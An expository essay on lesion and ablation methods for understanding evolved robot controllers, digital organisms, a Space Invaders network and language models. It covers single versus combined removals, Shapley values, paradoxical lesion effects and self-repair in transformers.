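Cliff and colleagues evolved eight populations for 100 generations and analysed the best controller from each of the two most successful populations. They called these controllers C1 and C2. Both drove to the centre, where C1 spun on the spot and C2 drove in tight circles.

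Each unit in these networks adds up the excitatory signals it receives, adds a little random noise and passes the result on. A unit with enough input can also inhibit other units, and any inhibition at all cuts the receiving unit's excitatory output to zero. C1's wiring diagram had 15 units and gave no idea how the controller worked. Cliff and colleagues simplified it as follows:

1. Delete every unit whose output goes nowhere, along with its connections.
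2. Record the activity of all the units while the robot drives to the centre, and delete those that stay inactive.
3. Delete the units that deal only with collisions, since the aim is to explain how the robot steers by sight.
4. Switch off the random noise inside the units and record again.
5. Redraw the network, ignoring the labels "input", "hidden" and "output" that its units had at the start.

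Eleven units remained. Most of this work was done on the diagram, and only switching off the noise changed the running controller. The robot did about as well without noise, and its path, which the noise had blurred, showed distinct phases. Cliff and colleagues remark that nobody who studies real nervous systems can switch off the noise in them.

Cliff and colleagues suspected that many of the discarded units and connections were vestigial, meaning that they had been useful in earlier generations but no longer were. Evolved networks look baffling partly because a wiring diagram does not distinguish vestigial parts from working ones. However, Cliff and colleagues inferred the parts' history from the final network and did not check whether the parts had been useful in C1's ancestors. Some may never have been useful.

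Some of the touch units survived the deletions, although the robot steered by sight. The search could connect any unit to any other, so an "input" unit could also receive signals from inside the network and pass them on. Touch sensors helped in early generations, when robots often bumped into the wall, but later generations typically relied on vision alone, which left the touch units available for other functions. In C1, unit 2 started as the input for a touch sensor and became an internal switch between approaching the centre and spinning.

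The switch works as follows. At the edge of the room, bright light on the sensors activates unit 2, which inhibits unit 12. The robot turns tightly until it faces the dark wall. The light level then falls, unit 2 becomes inactive, and unit 12 briefly becomes active, which turns the robot back the other way. When the light level rises again, unit 2 turns unit 12 off, but unit 13, which unit 12 had activated, stays active through a connection to itself. The robot now follows a wide curve towards the centre, where the black wall fills more of its view. The light level falls again, unit 2 stops inhibiting unit 12, and the robot spins.

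This explanation accounts for everything C1 does when there is no noise. However, Cliff and colleagues base it on the wiring and the recordings, and report no trial in which they clamped unit 2. If they are right, a robot with unit 2 clamped at zero should spin wherever it is, which would have been easy to check.

C2 works quite differently from C1. It drives backwards, and its light sensors point 60 degrees to either side of the robot's centre line, compared with 6 degrees for C1. The unit that receives the left sensor's signal could only inhibit the other units, and its input never became strong enough to do so, so C2 steers using only its right sensor.

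Some of C2's other units only relayed signals between units. Each relay halves the signal and doubles its delay. All the connections had a strength of one, but the search had in effect produced strengths of one half and two through relays and duplicate connections. Once Cliff and colleagues replaced the relays with weighted connections, they could see that C2 depends on unit 1. When the right eye receives enough light, unit 1 inhibits a motor unit and the robot turns tightly. Near the centre, the turn can continue indefinitely. Elsewhere, turning reduces the light and ends the turn, so the robot travels in a straight line with brief interruptions until it reaches the centre.

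The two populations both started from random networks and ended with nearly the same behaviour, so the behaviour alone could not have revealed the mechanism. The analysis also showed that both robots depend on the fixed proportions of the room they evolved in, because they recognise the centre by its brightness, which depends on the height of the wall relative to the width of the floor. Cliff and colleagues inferred this from the mechanism without having to change the room.

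### The robot that preferred triangles

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, moved from simulation to a real camera, which hung from a motorised frame and travelled around a mostly dark enclosure. From the camera's picture, the controller received only the average brightness of three circular patches, whose sizes and positions evolved along with the network. The experimenters first evolved controllers that approached a white target. They then put up a white paper rectangle and triangle, both 21 cm wide and 29.5 cm high, and changed the score to reward closeness to the triangle and penalise closeness to the rectangle. About 15 generations later, some controllers reliably approached the triangle and avoided the rectangle.

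The best controller used only two of its patches. It drove the robot straight ahead when patch 2 was bright and patch 1 was dark, and rotated it otherwise. The robot often started towards an edge of the rectangle, but as it got closer, white paper filled both patches and it turned away towards the triangle. When it approached the triangle, patch 1 also brightened, but a slight turn quickly darkened it again and the robot carried on. Harvey and colleagues attribute this to the layout of the patches relative to the geometry of the triangle, so the triangle's sloping side probably made the difference.

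They established this by tracing the active part of the network and working out which motor units would be on for each combination of bright and dark patches. They also started the robot from many positions and saw similar behaviour each time. They report no removal test, though their account predicts that a robot with patch 1 clamped to dark would also drive up to the rectangle. Nor do they describe trials with other shapes, such as an upside-down triangle or a narrower rectangle. The controller could certainly tell those two pieces of paper apart, but this doesn't show that it could recognise triangles.

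In the earlier experiments with a single target, the experimenters learned more by changing the surroundings. When they started the robots from new positions or moved the target, some robots chased spots of reflected light on the walls. Controllers that worked well by day did not work well at night under artificial light, and vice versa.

The controller that was best at following a moving target had another converted touch unit. A software error had disconnected the touch sensors and left one of their input units producing random values between 0 and 0.25. The network used this noise to drive the loops that made the robot turn on the spot when it could not see a target. Correcting the error might have damaged the controller, much as repairing a faulty power wire ruined some of the circuits Lohn described.

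### Knocking out a program one instruction at a time

An experimenter can test a computer program more systematically by removing its instructions one by one and running it again each time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues did this with digital organisms in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). Digital organisms are small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. The ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Programs that also computed any of nine logic functions received extra processing time.

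The hardest of the nine was EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Only one of the 26 available instructions, NAND, performs a logic operation, and a program needs at least five NAND operations to compute EQU. A program that computed EQU was rewarded with a 32-fold increase in speed.

In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the first program to compute EQU had 60 instructions. They replaced each one in turn with a null instruction, which does nothing, and recorded which functions the program could still perform. Thirty-five of the replacements left the program unable to compute EQU. The other 25 instructions may still have been useful, because the program also had to copy itself and could compute five of the simpler functions. Of the 35 instructions needed for EQU, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, and three were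 necessary for copying.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations that started under identical conditions. Lenski and colleagues repeated the test on the first program to compute EQU in each of those 23 populations. The number of necessary instructions ranged from 17 to 43, with a median of 28.

Lenski and colleagues suspected that the figure of 17 was too low, because the shortest program they had written by hand needed 19 instructions. Nobody had proved that 19 was the minimum, so the search might have found a program that needed fewer. On further examination, they found that the evolved program was partly redundant, so removing one instruction at a time had missed the instructions that had a backup. They therefore treat all their counts as minimum estimates.

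They also had a record of every mutation in the line of descent, which Cliff and colleagues lacked. EQU first appeared at the 111th genetic step from the ancestor. The mutation at step 110 had destroyed the program's ability to compute NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever carried that genome, yet the descendants of one of them took over the population. The harmful mutation might have been irrelevant to EQU and survived only because a very valuable mutation immediately followed it, or EQU might have needed it.

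Lenski and colleagues tested whether a harmful mutation was necessary for EQU by reversing it in the first program that computed EQU. The program lost EQU, so the mutation was necessary there. In four of the other 22 lineages, the mutation immediately before the one that produced EQU had also been harmful. Reversing it destroyed EQU in two of the four but not in the other two, where the harmful mutation had been inherited without contributing to EQU. Comparing a program's performance before and after each mutation would not have distinguished the necessary mutations from the unnecessary ones.

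### Shuffling a memory network

An experimenter can also scramble a signal instead of removing it. Zou, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory*, evolved a controller for a simulated robot in a maze with four reward sites. The robot had 320 seconds to visit all four, returning home after each visit, and lost points for repeating a route. The controller's 91 inputs (80 camera pixels, eight proximity sensors and three acceleration readings) fed 50 recurrent units. Recurrent units connect to one another in loops, so their activity at one moment affects the next, which the network can use as memory.

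The experimenters took the best controller from each of five evolutionary runs. At every time step, they shuffled either the readings from one type of sensor or one of the network's three sets of connection weights. The highest possible score was 5.

| Shuffled at every step | Mean fitness (± 95% margin) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65 ± 0.14 |
| Acceleration readings | 3.49 ± 0.16 |
| Proximity readings | 3.29 ± 0.16 |
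| Camera pixels | 3.21 ± 0.17 |
| Weights between recurrent units | 2.95 ± 0.11 |
| Weights from the inputs | 2.93 ± 0.085 |
| Weights to the motors | 2.84 ± 0.10 |

Zou and colleagues report that none of the sensor shuffles had a significant effect but all three weight shuffles did. For the input weights, however, they mark only the increase in the number of steps as significant in their table. They conclude that performance did not depend on any one type of sensor and that the dynamics of the recurrent network were key.

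The first conclusion is reasonable if it means that no single type of sensor was indispensable, but not if it means that the sensors hardly mattered. The experimenters used a strict threshold because they were making six comparisons, and an effect can miss such a threshold without being zero. Shuffling the camera pixels lowered the score by 0.44 points, more than half the drop from the worst weight shuffle, and the margins for the intact and camera-shuffled robots do not overlap. The experimenters also never shuffled all the sensors together. A camera and a proximity sensor can both detect a wall, so the robot may have relied on one when the other was shuffled.

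The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. Scrambling the weights fifteen times a second would also impair a controller with no memory. The experiment shows that the evolved weights matter, but not that the memory in the loops does. A more specific test would leave the weights unchanged and reset the recurrent units to zero at every step.

Robots with scrambled weights still scored almost 3 out of 5, probably with help from two features that had not evolved. Doors closed behind the robot to stop it from turning back, and a separate built-in program used the proximity sensors to steer it away from obstacles. Zou and colleagues did not remove these features to measure how much they contributed to the score.

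### Do evolved systems have parts with separate functions?

Functional decomposition explains a system by dividing it into parts and assigning each a function. C1 can be partly explained this way, because unit 2 is a switch. But Cliff and colleagues found no clearly identifiable structure in C2 or almost any of the other networks they analysed. Some researchers think this is to be expected of evolved systems, and that looking for the function of each part is often the wrong approach.

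The best-known case is an agent that Randall Beer evolved and analysed in a 2003 paper. It moves left and right along the floor of a simulated box while a single object falls towards it, and it has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven distance sensors feed five fully interconnected neurons, which drive two motor neurons. Each neuron's activity y changes according to the equation:

τᵢ × dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ × σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

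The constant τᵢ sets how slowly neuron i responds, wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, θⱼ is a fixed bias, σ is a function that maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and Iᵢ is the signal from a sensor, if the neuron has one. The equation shows why each of the five central neurons is hard to isolate. Its activity depends on the recent activity of the other four, which depends on the sensors. The sensor signals depend on where the agent has just moved, and the neurons control that movement.

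Beer therefore treated the network, the body and the falling object as one system and studied how its overall state changes. Clark's *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action* describes one of the most useful plots in the analysis. Its three axes are the object's height, the object's horizontal position relative to the agent, and the output of a single neuron, so the neuron has no special status. De Pinedo and Noble's *Mind/body problems?* reports that the analysis revealed no circle detector, no diamond detector and nothing resembling an internal picture of either shape. Beer concluded that the distinction between the shapes arises only as the network, its body and its surroundings interact. Beer's later abstract, *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, states that the proper unit of analysis is the whole of that system.

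On this view, a lesion to one neuron is hard to interpret because it changes where the agent moves, and so changes the input the other neurons receive afterwards. The rest of the system can also include another agent. In *The Dynamics of Social Interaction Among Evolved Model Agents* (2023), Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo studied pairs of simulated agents that keep up an interaction with each other, and replaced one partner with a decoy that oscillated at a fixed frequency and amplitude. Some decoys fooled the remaining agent, but one with the agent's own frequency and amplitude did not, which would have been hard to predict from the agent's network alone.

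Cliff and Noble (1997), in *Knowledge-based vision and simple visual machines*, had reached a similar position about the Sussex robots. They thought one could fully explain how C1 and C2 reach the centre, but they found no stored description of the goal and no step that compares the current view with one. They illustrate this with an imaginary robot, adapted from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, that turns towards a lamp and speeds up. Its control box holds just two amplified wires, each running from one sensor to the motor on the opposite side, but an engineer might guess that the box measures the two light signals, compares them with reference values and issues commands. Cliff and Noble admit that researchers who doubted the need for internal representations had an interest in not finding any, and that without a firm definition it is unclear how anyone would recognise one.

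This argument is mainly about representations, however, and a part can have a function without representing anything. Unit 2 in C1, for example, has a function even though it does not represent the room. An agent with no circle detector could therefore still have separable parts.

Clark accepts that Beer's analysis is impressive but worries that treating all the factors alike could hide real differences between them. For example, people sometimes read a "do not flush" sign, understand it and flush anyway. Explaining this seems to require at least two processes, one for understanding the sign and one for moving the hand. Beer's agent can't make that kind of mistake, so it may be too simple to show that the method works for more complicated minds. De Pinedo and Noble agree with Beer about representations, but they point out that Beer still has to call the agent a circle catcher. Somebody with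 only the equations might never discover what the activity was for.

The most practical reply is to try to decompose an agent like this one, as Paul Fitzpatrick did in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, written for a course at MIT. Fitzpatrick evolved a new agent for the same task, using an earlier design of Beer's, and studied its behaviour first. Changing the falling object from a circle to a diamond, or the reverse, affected the agent's choice only if it happened early enough. Beer had speculated that such an agent might distinguish smooth shapes from pointed ones, but the diamonds were also wider than the circles, at 42.4 units against 30. Changing the object's size showed that the agent was using width, since it avoided a circle 42.4 units wide and caught a diamond 30 units wide.

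Blinding the sensors one at a time gave confusing results, because the agent also needed them to approach the object and stay under it. Fitzpatrick therefore made one sensor at a time respond as if the opposite shape were falling, while the others responded to the real one. Only two of the seven sensors had much influence on the agent's choice. The periods in which these two detected the object overlapped when a diamond fell, but were separated by a gap when a circle fell. By varying the gap artificially, Fitzpatrick could make the agent do anything from catching the object to fleeing from it.

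The last step was to slightly disturb each of the five central neurons at different moments. Disturbing three of them made little difference at any time. Disturbing either of the other two could reverse the agent's choice, but only during a short period that roughly matched the period when changing the shape had worked. Recordings alone would not have singled out these two, because the activity of all five neurons was correlated with the object's width.

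This decomposition is partial. It identifies a cue, two sensors, two neurons and a critical period, but does not explain how the two neurons turn the gap into a decision, and Fitzpatrick could not trace the earlier differences in their activity to a cause. The agent is not the one in Beer's 2003 paper, so the analysis does not refute Beer's account of that agent. But it shows that a fully interconnected network can have parts that matter much more than others for a particular choice.

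Such findings may not carry over from one network to the next. Setzler and Izquierdo (2017), in *Adaptability and Neural Reuse in Minimally Cognitive Agents*, used Beer's design with circles and horizontal lines, and alternated the task during evolution between catching circles and catching lines. In the run they describe in most detail, the population took around 500 generations to adapt to each task the first time, but eventually adapted to each switch within about 30. The best agents before and after a switch had almost identical networks and scanned the object in the same way, yet did opposite things at the end. Agents from separate runs sometimes used the same scanning strategy with clearly different networks. It is therefore hard to tell what an agent does from its wiring diagram, and an explanation of one agent may not fit another that behaves in the same way.

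Evolved agents also differ in how much they depend on their bodies and surroundings. *Information and Dynamics in Brain Body Environment Systems*, an announcement by the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences of a talk by Beer, describes agents that see two objects fall in turn and must catch the second only if it is smaller than the first. Some of the evolved agents relied heavily on their own movements to compare the sizes, while others made the comparison largely inside the network.

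## Why can removing one part at a time mislead, and what do combined removals add?

Nobody knows in advance how an evolved controller works, so it is hard to tell whether an analysis of it is right. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by trying the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out the connections of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation of it to run the original video games.

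Jonas and Kording disabled the simulated transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still boot *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games.

A transistor isn't necessarily specific to *Donkey Kong* just because removing it stops that game and not the others. Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that any program can use. Suppose *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that needs to carry a 1 into the highest bit of a sum while it boots. Removing a transistor that handles this carry would stop only *Donkey Kong* among the three, but it would also stop a fourth game that needed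 the same carry.

This mistake comes from the choice of behaviours, and removing transistors in combination would not correct it. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from the removals if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation.

Removing any one of the 1,565 transistors had no measured effect, which could have several explanations. Some may be idle while these games boot, and others may affect something the test didn't measure. Still others may have a backup, which only combined removals would reveal.

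### Three pairs of parts

Three hypothetical versions of the robot that drives to a lamp each score 100 when intact. Each has two units, A and B, that an experimenter can remove.

- **Backup pair:** A and B both send the signal that turns the robot towards the lamp, and either signal is enough.
- **Joint pair:** A detects the lamp and B passes A's signal to the motors, so the robot scores nothing unless it has both.
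- **Suppressor pair:** The rest of the network steers perfectly well without A or B. A makes the robot spin on the spot, and B does nothing except inhibit A.

| | Backup pair | Joint pair | Suppressor pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with neither unit | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Score with A only | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Score with B only | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Score with both | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Loss from removing A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
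| Loss from removing B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Loss from removing both | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| Shapley value of B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Interaction term | −100 | +100 | +100 |

In the backup pair, removing either unit alone doesn't lower the robot's score, so an experimenter who tested only single removals would conclude that neither unit matters. This kind of redundancy led Lenski and colleagues to undercount the instructions that one of their programs needed to compute EQU. In the joint pair, single removals correctly show that the robot needs both units, but each removal takes away all 100 of the robot's points, so the two losses add up to 200.

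The suppressor pair is the most misleading case. Removing B alone destroys the robot's performance, so B looks like the unit that steers. But if the experimenter also removes A, the score returns to 100. This is a paradoxical lesion effect, in which a second removal restores behaviour that the first destroyed.

### Dividing the credit

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners. For the robot, we start with neither unit, add them one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change in score when it is added. Each unit's share is its average credit over all possible orders.

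In the backup pair, the first unit to join raises the score by 100 and the second adds nothing. In the joint pair, the first adds nothing and the second adds 100. Each unit in these two pairs therefore averages 50 over the two orders. In the suppressor pair, if A joins first, it lowers the score by 100 and B then raises it by 100. If B joins first, neither unit changes the score. A therefore averages −50 and B averages 50.

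For a system with n parts, the Shapley value of part i is:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [ v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ) ], summed over all n! orders

Here Pᵢ is the set of parts that come before i in a given order, and v(S) is the system's performance when only the parts in S are working.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, give the standard justification, which is that no other rule satisfies four conditions:

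1. The values add up to the difference between the intact system and the system with every part removed. (They add up to zero in the suppressor pair because that robot scores 100 without either unit.)
2. Two parts that make the same contribution to every combination get the same value.
3. A part that never changes the score gets zero.
4. If the score is the sum of two other scores, such as points for speed and points for accuracy, each part's value is the sum of its values for those two scores.

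These conditions are reasonable for sharing out money, but it is less clear what the result means for a machine. In the backup pair, removing A doesn't change the score if B is present and lowers it by 100 points if B is absent, so no experiment on that robot would show a loss of 50.

The averaging also loses information. The backup pair and the joint pair are organised in opposite ways, yet all four of their units have a Shapley value of 50. The interaction term distinguishes them:

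interaction of A and B = v(both) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither)

The interaction term is negative when the units can replace each other and positive when they achieve more together than separately. In robots this simple, removing one unit at a time would also have distinguished the two pairs. But suppose a third unit, C, could do the whole job of the joint pair. Removing any one of the three units would then leave performance unchanged, just as it would if all three were interchangeable backups. The interaction between A and B would still be positive in the robot with the joint pair and negative in the robot with three backups. The interaction term alone cannot distinguish the joint pair from the suppressor pair, since it is +100 for both. To tell all three pairs apart, an experimenter needs both the interaction term and the Shapley values.

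The number of combinations doubles with every added part, so for larger systems researchers estimate the values by sampling. They draw perhaps 1,000 orders at random and average each part's contribution over them.

### From foraging agents to a general method

Researchers developed multi-lesion methods partly to understand evolved agents. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, published in 2000, did not yet use Shapley values. They gave each neuron a contribution and looked for the set of contributions that best predicted how the network would perform after any combination of lesions:

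predicted performance = f (sum of the contributions of the intact neurons)

The algorithm estimates the contributions and the curve f from a sample of lesion experiments, improving each estimate in turn. It assumes only that f is smooth and never falls as the sum rises.

They first tried it on a network of ten neurons that they had wired by hand to include known pitfalls for lesion analysis. Single lesions missed the importance of three neurons that were partly redundant. Correlating each neuron's activity with performance ranked highly a neuron that had no influence. The new algorithm used 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of lesions and identified every neuron that mattered. On a test set of 230 combinations, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.998.

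They then analysed three evolved controllers for agents that searched for food. Earlier work had shown that each controller contained a "command neuron", which switched the network between very different modes of behaviour, and the algorithm assigned this neuron a high contribution in all three. The motor neurons got almost no contribution in an agent with a position sensor, but they got substantial contributions in two agents that used feedback from the motors as a form of memory. This also agreed with what was already known, so the results supported confidence in the algorithm but added little new knowledge about the agents.

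Like Shapley values, the method's contributions do not distinguish the backup pair from the joint pair. A and B have equal contributions in both, and only the shape of f differs. Because f is a single rising curve, the method also cannot describe every paradoxical effect. For example, no choice of contributions fits the results if removing either of two parts destroys the behaviour but removing both restores it.

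Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) tested a later version of the method on evolved agents in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*. It predicted the effects of multiple lesions much better than single lesions could, and they concluded that even simple nervous systems require multi-lesion analysis. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) then added the Shapley value in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* and called the result multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. The first versions needed the performance under every combination of lesions, or an approximation of it. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) introduced variants that need less data and applied them to foraging agents with up to 100 neural elements. Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin used the approach on agents evolved to count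 in *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*.

### A Space Invaders player with 19 neurons

The clearest demonstration of how single and combined removals differ came much later, in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022). Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved a controller for *Space Invaders*, in which the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen, dodges shots and fires at descending aliens. A separate network compressed each frame of the game into six numbers. The controller received the numbers for two frames at a time, because a single frame does not show which way the shots are moving. It had 12 inputs, six outputs (one for each possible action), one other neuron and 51 working connections.

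The search varied both the wiring and the connection strengths. Fakhar and Hilgetag ran it 32 times and kept the network with the highest score, 1,300 points. This network averaged only 337 over repeated games, so its 1,300 must have been partly luck. Random play averages 148 and a human player about 1,652. The network's average fell to 175 when Fakhar and Hilgetag fed it noise and to 129 when they shuffled its connection strengths. It had therefore learned to use its inputs, though it did not play well.

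Fakhar and Hilgetag first removed every neuron and every connection, one at a time, and let each damaged network play more than 8,000 games. Most neurons seemed not to matter. Removing either of two inputs, labelled −1 and −9, did the most harm. Removing neuron 0 did almost nothing.

The results for the connections did not fit this picture. Cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself was the most harmful removal and crippled the network, but cutting all 11 of neuron 0's connections, including that one, was harmless. The connection strengths were fixed throughout, so the network could not have relearned the game.

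They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, which required testing around 70,000 different combinations of lesions. Among the connections, the self-connection was again the most important. The connection from input −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative value, although removing it alone had made no difference. These two connections also had the strongest positive interaction of any pair. Removing the self-connection alone ruined the network's play, but removing the connection from input −4 as well restored it.

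To find out why, Fakhar and Hilgetag recorded the activity of the neurons involved. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input −4 strongly excites it, but its inhibitory self-connection keeps it quiet, which lets other outputs win. One of the most frequent winners is neuron 4, which depends on input −1, and this input tends to move in the opposite direction to input −4. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes overactive, and neuron 4 loses to it as input −1 weakens, so the cannon does nothing far too often. Cutting the connection from input −4 removes the excitation, so neuron 0 stays quiet with or without its self-connection.

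This is the suppressor pair from the table, with the connection from input −4 as A and the self-connection as B. An engineer would have deleted the harmful connection, but the evolutionary search added a second one to cancel it.

Fakhar and Hilgetag's explanation fits the two connections very well but neuron 0 less well. Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of any neuron, which they trace to its self-connection. However, removing the whole neuron also removes the harmful input, which is why its removal did no damage in the intact network. Neuron 0 must make more difference when other neurons are also missing, and the mechanism they describe does not explain why.

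They also calculated how much each single removal changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. The removals that changed these correlations most also hurt performance most, but the changes in correlation had no relationship with the Shapley values. Such agreement can give single removals false support, because both measurements came from single removals and shared the same weakness.

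Neuroscientists had discovered paradoxical lesion effects in animals long before. In 1966 James Sprague reported on cats that had lost vision on one side after damage to the opposite side of the cortex. According to *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect*, their vision partly recovered when Sprague removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, on the undamaged side of the brain. Sprague proposed that this structure had been inhibiting its counterpart on the damaged side. *Cortical Visual Impairment in Childhood* describes a similar case in an adult with a midbrain tumour, who stopped ignoring the left side of the visual field after further damage to the opposite colliculus. Such recoveries are hard to interpret because a living brain can reorganise itself after injury. The *Space Invaders* network could not reorganise itself, so inhibition between competing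 parts is enough to produce the effect.

### What the values leave unexplained

Fakhar and Hilgetag stress that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes. They used the values to choose which connections to examine, and the recordings to find out what those connections did. They recommend using single removals to test a specific hypothesis rather than to map functions onto parts.

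They also call the rankings from single removals biased, which seems too strong. When parts are added in random order, about half of the others are already present, on average, when a given part is added, so most of the evidence for its Shapley value comes from badly damaged networks. Gregory's warning about the howling radio applies to these networks even more than to a network that has lost one neuron. Removing neuron 0 alone correctly shows that the intact player can manage without it, but it would be a mistake to conclude that neuron 0 has no role.

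Medical data pose a further problem, because researchers cannot choose which combinations of brain regions a stroke damages. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* warns that Shapley analysis handles dependencies between lesions mainly in theory, when the data are complete. In practice, a statistical model has to predict the effects of the missing combinations, and its predictions can be biased. Researchers studying an artificial network can test those combinations directly if they have enough computing time.

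Dixit and colleagues applied the method to Mixtral, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight subnetworks called "experts", 256 in total, and the model uses only two per layer for each piece of text. With 1,000 random orders, the analysis took just under nine days on one graphics processor. One expert dominated, while others were redundant. Experts are far larger than the neurons of a *Space Invaders* player, so this analysis is coarser. Like the analysis of that player, it shows which parts matter but not how they work.

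### Self-repair in language models

In the backup pair, B does the same thing whether or not A is there. In a language model, however, when an experimenter removes one part, others often change their output in a way that compensates for the loss. This is called self-repair, and it happens within a single run, without further training.

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and a final step converts the total into a score for every possible next word. Attention layers bring in information from earlier in the text, and each contains several units called heads that work in parallel. MLP layers process the information at each position. Because the outputs are summed, an experimenter can calculate how much a layer adds directly to the score of the highest-scoring word, then remove the layer and measure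 how far that score falls. One would expect the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since the removal may also disrupt later layers.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that in most cases the score fell by less than expected. They studied a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, they removed attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more. Some late MLP layers, which normally push down the score of the leading word, also pushed it down less. In the middle of the network, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost score, so a removal that should have lowered the score by 10 points lowered it by about 3.

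Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate for removed parts because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that training may occasionally break some part of the network, which would favour networks that still work when a part fails, but they did not test this.

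They also use simple algebra to show why a removal can have no effect. Let x be the output of one part, normally equal to u, and let a later part add f to it, giving y = x + f.

- If f = −x, the later part always cancels the earlier one, and y is always 0.
- If f = 0 when x = u, and f = u otherwise, the later part is a perfect substitute, and y is always u.

In both cases, removing x leaves y unchanged, so the removal cannot distinguish a part whose work never reaches the output from one so well protected that losing it doesn't change the output. McGrath and colleagues conclude that a small effect does not show that a part is unimportant, and that more important parts may well be better protected.

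### Finding the backups

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured self-repair in a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, known as name movers, help it write the right name. The intact model scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John". When the three name movers are removed, the difference is still 2.29.

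Eight other heads make up most of the difference. Their direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers were removed. Removing all 11 heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, the same pattern as in the backup pair. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their normal output to prevent them from responding. This reduced the margin by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response helps preserve the margin.

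Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to reveal such a backup. Suppose a head has zero activity as long as the name movers are working, and neither small changes to it nor removing it has any effect. A head with no role at all would give the same results. Only a test with the name movers removed can distinguish the two.

Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each head, first with the name movers present and then without them, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. They show that this growth equals the sum of all the interaction terms that link the head to the removed set, including those that involve three or more heads. They calculate interactions from losses rather than scores, so a backup has a positive interaction in their paper. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time,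 compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model alone. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method's figure was only 40%, so it was not just responding to damage in general.

The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. The ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also finds only the backups for the heads the researcher has removed, so the researcher must already know the main heads.

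### Backups or counterweights?

How the compensating parts work is still unclear. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found several causes of self-repair. One is that the model rescales its running total before the final step, so when a large contribution is removed, the remaining ones count for more. Another is that a small number of neurons normally oppose an earlier head, and their opposing output weakens when that head is removed. The paper concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

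Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were already counteracting the removed part in the intact model, rather than switching on after the removal, and that the removal takes away the effect they were counteracting.

If part A contributes 10 points and part C contributes 2 points minus half of A's contribution, then C contributes −3 in the intact model and the total is 7. Removing A raises C's contribution to 2, which is then the total. The loss is 5 instead of 10, so C appears to have compensated for the removal of A, although the rule that determines C's contribution did not change.

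Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that judged statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting the signal in these neurons, the researchers reduced it in steps until it reversed, and measured the contribution of other units at each step. If a backup switched on, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. The contributions instead followed roughly straight lines. Of the 81 units that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to the signal.

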